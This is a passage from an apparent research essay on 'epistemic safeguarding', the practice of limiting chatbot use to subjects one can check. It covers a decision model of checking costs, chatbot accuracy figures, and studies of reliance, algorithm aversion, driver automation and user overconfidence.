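| 0.90 | 500 | no check possible | −41 | none | Don't use |
| 0.90 | 500 | 0.8 | −41 | −2.45 | Don't use |

Checking is worthwhile when the losses it prevents, (1 − p)dL, exceed its cost, c, plus the value of the right answers it leads the user to reject, pfb. At p = 0.9 and L = 50, a check has to catch at least 29% of errors to be worthwhile, so a user who catches only one in five would do better to accept answers unchecked. At p = 0.99 and the same L, even a perfect check wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would prevent losses of only 0.5 per question and cost 1.

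The last row poses a problem for epistemic safeguarding. This user catches four errors in five, which most people would call knowing the subject, but can still expect to lose by using the chatbot. With a loss of 500 and a chatbot that errs one time in ten, the user has to catch about 85% of errors before using the chatbot is better than not using it. The ability to check is therefore a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes.

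For someone who can't check at all, safeguarding means accepting a payoff of 0. That is the right choice at L = 50 if the chatbot is right less than 83% of the time, and at L = 500 if it is right less than 98% of the time. Above these thresholds, the user would gain from using the chatbot, and the forgone gain grows as chatbots improve. At L = 50, it is 4 per question when p is 0.9 and 9.4 when p is 0.99. The strategy therefore suits unreliable chatbots and high stakes, and someone who adopted it in 2022 and never reconsidered it would now be giving up much more than they were then.

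The model sets the value of skipping the chatbot at 0, but a user who skips it may ask a librarian instead, which is usually worth more. It also leaves out two ways the variables may be related. The benefit b may be small on a subject the user knows well, because they have less to gain from the answer. And d may fall as p rises, if the errors that developers remove are the ones that were easy to spot. Illingworth's experience suggests this, since invented references have given way to overstated summaries of real papers. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 at L = 500 but d drops from 0.8 to 0.2, checked use is worth 4.405, slightly less than the 4.9 from unchecked use.

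### Users rarely know the odds

A defender of safeguarding can reply that calibrated trust assumes the user knows how reliable the chatbot is on a given subject. People have some idea of what they themselves know, but hardly anyone knows how often a chatbot is right about, for example, Portuguese tenancy law.

A good argument for checking is that it works reasonably well even when users don't know which subjects a chatbot is reliable on. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time on half of a user's subjects and 81% on the other half, and the user knows only the 90% average. At L = 50, unchecked answers are worth 9.4 on the first half and −1.4 on the second. With a check that catches 80% of errors, they are worth about 8.3 and 4.8.

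It is a weaker argument for avoiding unchecked use. If L is only 5, unchecked use is worthwhile whenever the chatbot is right more than a third of the time, and users can be confident of that on most subjects without measuring its accuracy. Users may also be wrong about d, which matters just as much in the model.

A user could try to estimate p from experience. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, uses the standard statistical result that after k audited drafts with no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k). In the decision model at L = 50, 17 right answers in a row would show with that confidence that p is above the 83% threshold. At L = 500, it would take 152. This works only if the questions are a fair sample of the kind the user means to ask and the user knows that every answer was right.

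A user with no way of checking answers can't do the count. But many people who couldn't judge an answer from memory could look up 17 answers in an evening, and then rely on the chatbot for similar low-stakes questions. Safeguarders who never ask about unfamiliar subjects don't collect this evidence. They learn only how well the chatbot does on subjects they know, and that may not carry over to the rest.

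Lijo also calculates how much time a worker loses by misjudging the AI's error rate, assuming they check for longer when they think it errs more often. In an example where it takes five minutes on average to find an error, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 once the extra errors they miss are counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. This supports caution, though the cautious worker in Lijo's model checks for longer and keeps using the tool.

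### How accurate chatbots are now

Published tests can supply a rough estimate of p, though they differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of a factual-recall test, covers business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Everyday accuracy should be higher, because the questions are hard and the testers had just removed those that models had largely mastered.

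That 68% is a share of all questions, including those the model declined to answer. A user needs to know how often the answers they receive are right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, using the earlier question set, that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% of the total right, so about 72% of its attempts were right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or partly answered the others. A model that got half the questions right and gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest would be right about 96% of the time when it committed to an answer.

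In the decision model with L = 50, unchecked use is worth −6.8 at 72% and 7.6 at 96%. Whether an unchecked answer to a hard question is worth having can therefore depend on the chatbot, and the one with the highest accuracy score isn't necessarily the safest.

The best choice of model also depends on the subject. On an earlier leaderboard for the same test, Artificial Analysis found that models from three different labs led across the six domains, and it advised people to choose a model for their intended use.

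Chatbots' accuracy on more ordinary questions is also uneven. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on a study of seven chatbots, in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, so most of the wrong answers had a small L. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. ChatGPT was wrong or out of date one time in ten, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and Claude one time in three. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

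*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes research in which major models failed in 57% of cases on financial questions. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers on news topics contained at least one factual error.

The researchers set questions of different difficulty and counted errors differently, so these figures shouldn't be read as a ranking of subjects. Longer answers also have more chances to go wrong. If an answer contains ten separate facts and each is right 96.5% of the time, there is a 30% chance that at least one is wrong. A reader who wants only one of those facts has a 3.5% chance of getting a wrong one, much lower than the error rate for the whole answer suggests.

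Accuracy also varies with time and place, which makes Lee and See's concept of specificity useful. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated policies as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A user in Scotland could therefore have well-calibrated trust in a chatbot's overall knowledge of British rules and still get the English rule.

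Given this spread, a user can't use a published average as p for their own question. *When Should Users Check* (2025) addresses the same problem for AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. It sensibly recommends estimating reliability from real use as well as from test scores, and suggests that future systems could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent seems.

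### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study decisions made with AI advice increasingly measure appropriate reliance, because people's stated trust turned out to predict their behavior poorly. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They use a 2023 definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. In the decision model, this means a high detection rate and a low false rejection rate. Overreliance is acting on wrong answers that the check misses, and underreliance is discarding right ones.

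About half of the studies count how often people end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. This can overstate how well people judge advice, because some would have given the same answer without it. Ten studies use a stricter measure. Participants answer first, then see the advice, and the researchers look only at cases where exactly one of the two is right. They record how often people keep a right answer despite wrong advice, and how often they switch from a wrong answer to the right advice.

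Neither measure accounts for the effort of checking. At p = 0.99 and L = 50, a user who accepts every answer gets the best result in the decision model, but by this definition they are not relying appropriately, because they never tell right answers from wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis accept that implication and call such a user merely compliant. This standard is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know whether doctors improve on the machine's results, but it seems too strict for someone asking how long to boil an egg.

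These experiments also can't show epistemic safeguarding, because participants receive advice without choosing whether to ask for it. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and in 45% of the studies the tasks were unrelated to their expertise. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy the system is and recording how much people rely on it. Someone who avoids unfamiliar subjects regardless of the system's accuracy would look badly calibrated in such a test, even if they never acted on a wrong answer.

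### What checking costs

Research on the effort of verification comes closer to the reasoning behind safeguarding. In 2023 Fok and Weld argued that the usefulness of AI assistance depends more on how easily people can verify it than on how accurate it is. In the same year Vasconcelos and colleagues found in experiments that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. Lijo has since put both ideas into a formal model, in which workers decide how long to check instead of applying a check of fixed quality.

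As the AI improves, a worker who knows its error rate spends less time checking, and, surprisingly, just as many errors get through per hundred tasks as before. This holds until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worth the time. In Lijo's example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, that point comes at an error rate of about 0.85%. Making answers easier to check does reduce the errors that get through, which supports Fok and Weld.

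Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers that checked drafts against company filings. When he told a reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may well behave differently, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the same worry that they might stop checking altogether if AI becomes accurate often enough.

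People's accounts of their own habits fit the idea that stakes matter. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used chatbots. About 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. A quarter said it depended on the consequences of an error. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when it was fine to be wrong, and 70 to 80% when the information had to be correct. In Lee and See's terms, this person is describing reliance rather than trust, because the chatbot's accuracy doesn't change with the importance of the question.

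Another participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, "especially in areas where I have no knowledge myself", but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. This participant applied epistemic safeguarding only where L is high, which does better in the decision model than applying it everywhere. These are self-reports, though, and Ryser and colleagues noticed that some people who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically.

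*PA-User* (2026) builds similar behaviour into simulated users, who accept, verify or discard each item according to their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. The simulation assigns stakes of 0.95 to medicine and 0.20 to simple explanations of everyday topics. If all stakes are zero, the simulated users accept everything.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the common assumption that people check less as they trust more, and notes that nobody had directly tested it in everyday conversations with chatbots. Checking also takes less effort in these conversations than in many of the settings on which the theory is based. A chatbot user can often compare a fact with another source in a minute, while someone using a professional decision aid may have no independent check available when they have to decide. How a tool displays its uncertainty can also affect how much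 people check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw one format consulted outside sources less, and one of them said the tool had already summarised all the key information.

The effort a chatbot requires can also drive people away, even when it would have served them well. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), long-term users described assuming that an answer was wrong until they had checked it. Some had stopped using the tool even for tasks it could do, because prompting it, then verifying and repairing its answers, took more effort than their old way of working. This effort kept them away regardless of how much they knew about the subject.

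## How it differs from other ways people adjust their reliance on machines

Some long-term chatbot users abandoned a tool that would have helped them, which is an old problem with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called it disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation. They defined misuse as relying on a machine too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Abuse was their term for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform. Use was an operator's voluntary choice to switch the automation on or off.

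Epistemic safeguarding is a pattern of use in this sense. It is also disuse whenever someone doesn't ask a question the chatbot would have answered correctly, as it probably would if asked why bread rises.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a cockpit warning catches 99% of engine faults and goes off wrongly on 1% of healthy flights. If one flight in a thousand has a fault, about ten warnings in eleven will be false, and crews may start to ignore them. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot user's suspicions. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, and the user's check catches 80% of errors but rejects 5% of right answers, then about six in seven of the rejected answers will be right. A user who keeps finding that their doubts were groundless may well stop doubting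 the chatbot's answers.

Restricting chatbots to subjects one can check does nothing to prevent complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little because one assumes it is working. Someone can keep strictly to their own field and still skim the answers. In the last of four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. However, attitudes are an unreliable guide here, as the complacency-scale experiment in Lee and See's review showed.

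### Quitting after a visible error

After watching ChatGPT fail, the Greek students limited it to subjects they could check. The best-known research on people who watch a machine fail suggests they would have stopped using it altogether. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used that term for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better.

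In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how past students had ranked among their classmates, using real application data, and a statistical model did the same. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the results of 15 forecasts by the model, 15 of their own, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

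People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts earned $1.38. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. People showed the same pattern when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so hurt pride can't be the whole explanation. They consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but did not consistently lose confidence in the human after seeing the larger human errors.

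Participants who hadn't seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecasts, so this isn't a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment, and they describe the earlier evidence as mixed. For example, people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes, but in studies of logic problems they agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer.

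In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants had to use the model for all ten applicants or for none. They could not use it for those with ordinary records and judge the unusual ones themselves. The Greek students could use a chatbot for some questions and not others, and they said they would. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be reluctance to hand over the whole job, and people who could keep part of it might behave more like the Greek students. Nobody seems to have tested this with chatbots.

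### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

People also weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. The operators in Lee's simulated plant could run three controllers automatically or by hand, and they regularly rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. In Lee's model, trust, self-confidence and stable differences between individuals accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how often operators used the automatic controllers. A fault's effects on trust were spread over several trials. In 1994, Lee and Moray published the theory that operators tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise tend to take manual control.

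The business school forecasts provide some support for this. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target, people became more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.67 under the harder payment rules). Their confidence in the model didn't change significantly, but they chose it less often.

In Lee and Moray's account, operators who are confident in their own skill turn the machine off. People who practise epistemic safeguarding do the opposite, using the chatbot when they are confident in their own knowledge. By Lee and Moray's account, a student who is good at history and poor at chemistry would write the history essay alone and ask the chatbot about chemistry. Under the Greek students' rule, the same student would ask it about history instead.

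The conflict comes from two kinds of confidence. Lee's operators judged whether they could do the job themselves, while safeguarders judge whether they could catch a mistake. The two often go together, but not always. A bilingual novelist might take an hour to find a good translation for a pun and a few seconds to recognise one.

### When distrust spreads

A fault in one part of a machine can make people distrust the parts that still work. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a car with a failing adaptive cruise control, a system that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated systems.

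In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 people monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task, as if flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system instead of judging each separately. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the effect persisted in later experiments with four and eight gauges, where only one aid was unreliable. In the eight-gauge version, false alarms spread more distrust than missed faults did.

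Rice and colleagues also asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake gave lower trust ratings to the plane's other automated devices too, including the autopilot and the video screen in the seat. A story about a faulty fuel light in a rental car had a similar effect on another 120 people. Of the personal characteristics the researchers recorded, only how negatively people felt when automated devices failed predicted how far distrust spread. Participants were rating imaginary journeys, so the results don't show what passengers or drivers would do.

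Some spread of doubt from one part of a machine to others is reasonable. If a plane's oxygen masks drop for no reason, other parts may also have been poorly maintained. Spreading doubt is more justified with a chatbot, because the same model usually answers on every subject. The 20 Greek students who thought ChatGPT's warning referred to calculations had limited their doubts to one component.

Safeguarding therefore seems to require system-wide doubt. A student who concluded only that ChatGPT is bad at geography would keep asking it about unfamiliar history. The students' rule makes sense only if errors can occur on any subject, including those where they haven't yet seen one. Once they held that view, they planned to keep using the chatbot where they could catch its errors and avoid it elsewhere, rather than use it a little less for everything.

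### Drivers who keep to certain roads

Many drivers use assistance on some roads and not on others, which is the closest parallel to epistemic safeguarding outside chatbots. *Is automation used where it's intended?* (IIHS, 2019) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, and MIT, in which volunteers drove a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Evoque drivers used adaptive cruise control for 40% of their miles on freeways, where the makers intend people to use it, but for only 7% of their miles on other main roads.

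Some volunteers ignored the boundary. One Evoque driver used cruise control for 41% of their miles on those other main roads, and *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation* (Reagan, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes such cases as potential misuse. The manuals may have contributed, as some say only that a system is for "highway use", which could mean several kinds of road.

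In interviews with 103 Tesla users for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), several drivers said they kept the system off in heavy traffic. One used it only where they would feel comfortable training a brand-new driver. This is a lot like safeguarding, because a driving instructor knows the learner may make mistakes and picks roads where there will be time to step in.

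Drivers seem to decide when to use cruise control mostly by what the road demands of the car, and less by how well they can supervise it at the time. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) reports a simulator experiment in which the complexity of the surroundings affected how much people used cruise control. Distracting the driver had no significant effect, although participants said that both influenced how safe they felt. Someone who practises epistemic safeguarding instead decides mostly by how well they can check the chatbot's answers. Chatbot errors are also harder to notice than a car drifting towards the kerb, because a wrong date looks like any other date.

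### What chatbot users say they do after a hallucination

Unlike the Greek study, the survey by Ryser and colleagues asked adults about their everyday use. It ran online in December 2024 and early January 2025, with four multiple-choice and 11 open questions. About two thirds of the 187 chatbot users who took part said they had come across hallucinations, and another 14% weren't sure.

Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. People who lost trust usually kept using ChatGPT. Two said they had reduced their use, and a few others had gone back to older sources, including one who had returned to "normal 'googling'". Another had grown suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before.

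Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context without becoming generally mistrustful. That seems right for some respondents, including the quarter who checked more when the stakes were higher, but only 11% said they consciously adapted their trust to the situation. The largest group reported no change in trust, though some of them may have expected errors from the start. The reported loss of trust is also hard to interpret because the questionnaire contained an example of a hallucination. At least two respondents seem to have lost trust when they read it, and one of them wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether, as one would expect from research on algorithm aversion.

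The clearest difference is that the Greek students mostly talked about choosing their subjects, while these adults talked about how hard they would check an answer once they had it.

The respondent who would never trust ChatGPT on important questions outside their own knowledge also said they used chatbots "for all areas of my life", and were more likely to verify an answer if an error would matter more or if they knew less about the subject. So they apparently did ask about unfamiliar subjects, and considered both the stakes and their own knowledge when deciding how much to check an answer.

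Another respondent came closer to safeguarding, though they mentioned no rule. They had ChatGPT shorten or rearrange texts they had written, so they could judge the results as Illingworth judged the summary of his paper, and they kept only what they liked. A third kept ChatGPT out of their university studies, which resembles safeguarding, but they did so because they wanted to do the work themselves.

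### How common unchecked use is

Larger surveys suggest that many people use answers without checking them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a global survey carried out for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, and 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). Ryser and colleagues report that 66% of employees in the survey relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half had made mistakes at work by relying on it too much. In Australia, 57% had relied on output without evaluating it and 59% had made mistakes because of AI (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025).

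These figures are probably compatible with Ryser and colleagues' survey, in which 89% said they checked always or selectively. People who check selectively also leave some answers unchecked, and together with those who never check, they make up 62% of respondents, close to the global 66%. The questions differed, so the match may be partly luck. In a more discouraging survey by the consulting firm EY, which Ryser and colleagues also cite, only 27% of users in Germany verify AI content.

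Unchecked use isn't always misuse. An employee can reasonably accept a chatbot's synonym for "important" without looking it up. The figures on mistakes are closer to a measure of misuse, although they depend on people noticing and admitting the mistakes.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Neither question directly covers checking. Still, a rule against using a chatbot when one doesn't know the answer would go against the habits many of these users describe.

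### Students who sort their questions by task or topic

Seeing a chatbot make an error doesn't always change how people use it. Rind, Bhatti and Chellappan (*From Blind Trust to Critical Inquiry*, 2026) interviewed 13 undergraduates at a university in Oman twice each and sorted them into four types. Five were "naïve believers", who treated ChatGPT as an authority like a teacher or an encyclopedia. Two were "over-reliant users", who accepted its answers mainly because they were short of time. One student from each of these two groups had handed in a wrong answer from ChatGPT and learned it was wrong only from a teacher. Both still described relying on its answers without checking, so the error had led to neither aversion nor safeguarding.

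The four "strategic skeptics" are the most like safeguarders. One used ChatGPT to debug code but was wary of it on complex algorithms. Another used it for lesson plans but turned to journals and archives for questions about policy. Like safeguarders, they restricted their use of it, but they did so by task, according to what they thought ChatGPT did well. One of them liked it for an overview of a topic, which a safeguarder might avoid if the topic was new. The remaining two students, the "critical evaluators", asked about anything and then compared the answer with journal articles or other reliable sources. Rind and colleagues chose the 13 students for their variety, so the group sizes can't be used to estimate how common each approach is elsewhere.

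In *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), American students described a different boundary. Twenty students spent ten minutes learning how the internet works and ten learning how the power grid works, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The researchers had first confirmed that the students knew next to nothing about either. In interviews afterwards, one student said they trusted the answers because such well-known facts had been online for so long. Another wanted the basics in a few simple words before doing more research, and found Google's many different explanations frustrating. A third preferred Google for depth because it offered a range of opinions.

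Some of these students favoured ChatGPT at the beginning, when they knew least, as long as the topic seemed well established. This is an informal version of calibrated trust, and nearly the opposite of the Greek students' rule. But one participant raised the worry behind safeguarding, that someone who relies only on ChatGPT can never tell whether it is wrong, which Divekar and colleagues call a catch-22.

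People who can't judge an answer may also fall back on its appearance. For *College Students' Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, Choi, Bak and colleagues interviewed 25 American students in 2023. They describe three ways students treat an answer. Students with enough motivation and ability examine the content, those with less of either use superficial cues such as length or references, and some don't evaluate it at all. Safeguarding would add a fourth option, which is not to ask a chatbot about subjects one can't check.

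Chat logs offer a rare record of what students do after something goes wrong, rather than what they say they do. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had sent or received between December 2022 and January 2024. An apology from ChatGPT was the best predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. Signs of strain, such as rewording a prompt or expressing frustration, predicted giving up. The apologies may not be what brought students back, since heavy users may receive more of them.

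If repaired errors do encourage people, though, they might move towards familiar subjects without following any deliberate rule. Students can only complain about mistakes they notice, and they are more likely to notice them on subjects they know. The logs don't show whether this happens, and an apology doesn't prove that the new answer is right.

### What happens when the system improves

These behaviours also differ in how they change when the machine improves. There is little direct evidence of this, but some comes from the Volvo drivers. A software update during the study improved Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, and drivers' use of it rose from 11% to 20% of freeway miles. IIHS compared different people before and after the update, so the two groups may already have had different habits. Still, it makes sense that people who set a boundary by what the machine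 can do would move it when the machine gets better.

A safeguarder has no such reason to move their boundary, because it shifts only when they learn something. This has a growing cost in the decision model, but it also protects users if an update makes a chatbot worse on some subject and nobody notices. Except for the entry for drivers, the last column of the table is inferred from the definitions and experiments above.

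| Behaviour | What triggers it | What it changes | When the system improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Trust beyond what the system can do | How closely one relies (too closely) | Does less harm, but may become more common |
| Disuse | False alarms, or too much effort | Whether one relies | Continues until the person tries the system again |
| Complacency | Assuming that the system is working | How closely one monitors | Probably grows, as failures become rarer |
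| Algorithm aversion | Seeing the algorithm make a mistake | Whether one relies | May persist as long as some errors are visible |
| Weighing trust against self-confidence | A fault, or a change in one's own skill | Whether one relies, for each function | Use rises gradually as trust recovers |
| System-wide distrust | A fault in one component | How much one trusts every component | Eases if the faulty component improves |
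| Keeping to certain roads | Complex surroundings or heavy traffic | Where one relies | Drivers used the improved system for more miles |
| Adjusting to the stakes | The cost of being wrong | How closely one checks | Less checking at the same stakes, if users notice |
| Epistemic safeguarding | Learning that the chatbot can be wrong on any subject | Where one relies | No change until the user learns more |

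## Whether knowing a subject lets people catch errors in it

Epistemic safeguarding protects a user only if three premises hold:

1. People know which subjects they know well enough to check.
2. When they ask a chatbot about those subjects, they compare its answers with what they know.
3. The comparison exposes the errors.

People who overrate their knowledge will use the chatbot on subjects they cannot check. On subjects they do know, the share of errors they catch is roughly the share of claims they check against what they know, multiplied by the share of errors that such a check exposes. For example, a historian who would recognise 90% of the false claims in a passage if they checked each one, but who checks only half of them, catches 45%.

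### Whether people know what they know

People who feel expert in a field often claim to know of things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were made up. The higher people rated their knowledge of finance, the more familiar they said they were with the made-up terms. The pattern persisted in another experiment, even though the researchers warned people that some terms would be fake. They also gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable, and those people then claimed to know more non-existent American towns.

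Something similar happens when a chatbot makes something up. An invented tax rule sounds like the real ones, and someone who considers themselves good with money may think they remember it because it sounds familiar.

In the best-known study of overconfidence among chatbot users, ChatGPT raised people's scores, but they overestimated those scores about as much as people working without it did. The study is therefore less damaging to safeguarding than it first appears. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help. They got about 13 right and thought they had got 16.5. In a second experiment, which offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment, people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems and people without it by 3.9.

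The participants also rated their confidence in each answer. On a measure of how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, they scored about 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it. Most of the scores that Yona and colleagues collected for language models on the same measure were between 0.70 and 0.85, though on different questions.

In both experiments, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2, so technical understanding accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people who rate themselves generously on one scale may do the same on another. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, that AI literacy may be very technical and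 not really help people use these systems well.

People aren't always overconfident either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test, and on average they did better than predicted, by 0.93 questions in the group that had worked without AI and 0.53 in the group that had used AI with no extra support. Their confidence was also a better guide to which answers were right than it was in the logic experiments.

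None of the participants had to say which subjects they knew, so the studies test the premise only indirectly. The premise could also survive a fair amount of overconfidence, because someone who overrates their knowledge of every subject equally can still tell that they know history better than chemistry. But safeguarding also requires them to decide which subjects they know well enough to check, and they will include some they only half know.

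Self-ratings may also be poor guides to behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task nor how well they did. The Greek students' confidence that they would catch errors was a similar self-rating.

### Whether people check on familiar ground

People who use chatbots only on subjects they know might check the answers less because they feel safe there. One respondent to the survey by Ryser and colleagues said they checked less on familiar subjects. This is a sensible way to use limited effort, but it leaves those subjects with the least protection.

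The experiment by Yazan and colleagues provides some evidence that people who feel more familiar with a topic accept more of a chatbot's answers without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated their familiarity with the topic after each question. For each standard deviation of extra familiarity, the odds of accepting a wrong answer rose by about half, and the odds of accepting a right one by about 40%. Familiarity did not predict whether participants opened other sources or questioned the chatbot further.

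Average familiarity was only about 2 on a seven-point scale, so this result mostly compares people who knew nothing about a topic, such as plant diversity in South America, with people who knew a little. It is not a result about experts. Participants also rated their familiarity after answering, and someone who had just accepted a fluent explanation may have felt that the topic was familiar all along.

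Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, recruited 85 people for their differing knowledge. Participants played a homeowner who wants to cut the energy bill, and used GPT-4o to find the five best changes in behaviour. The researchers expected those with strong knowledge of home energy to talk to the chatbot for longer, because they would want to check its suggestions, but these participants did not. Most participants wrote short prompts and left the analysis to the chatbot. Only one of 20 measures, the rate at which participants identified appliances, differed significantly between the groups, and that difference came from AI literacy, not knowledge of energy.

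Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold produce one false positive on average when there are no real differences, so even that difference may be due to chance. The study could also have missed real differences, because the groups had only about 21 people each and participants rated their own knowledge.

Neither study could detect the check that safeguarders rely on, which is comparing an answer with what they remember. This takes a second or two and leaves no trace in a browser history or chat log. An energy engineer who read a suggestion, saw that it was sound and moved on would look the same in those records as someone who hadn't thought about it. The results therefore show only that knowledgeable people don't do more visible checking. To find out whether they check at all, researchers have to give them wrong answers and count how many they accept.

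(What people plan to do is a poor substitute for such a count. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On easy versions of the tasks, it was 38% against a stated 20%.)

### Accepting wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, counted how many of a chatbot's wrong answers people accepted, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants were given seven puzzles and could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the page. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others,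 always with a short explanation.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they rejected its answer only 20% of the time if it was wrong and 7% of the time if it was right. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for people without it), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

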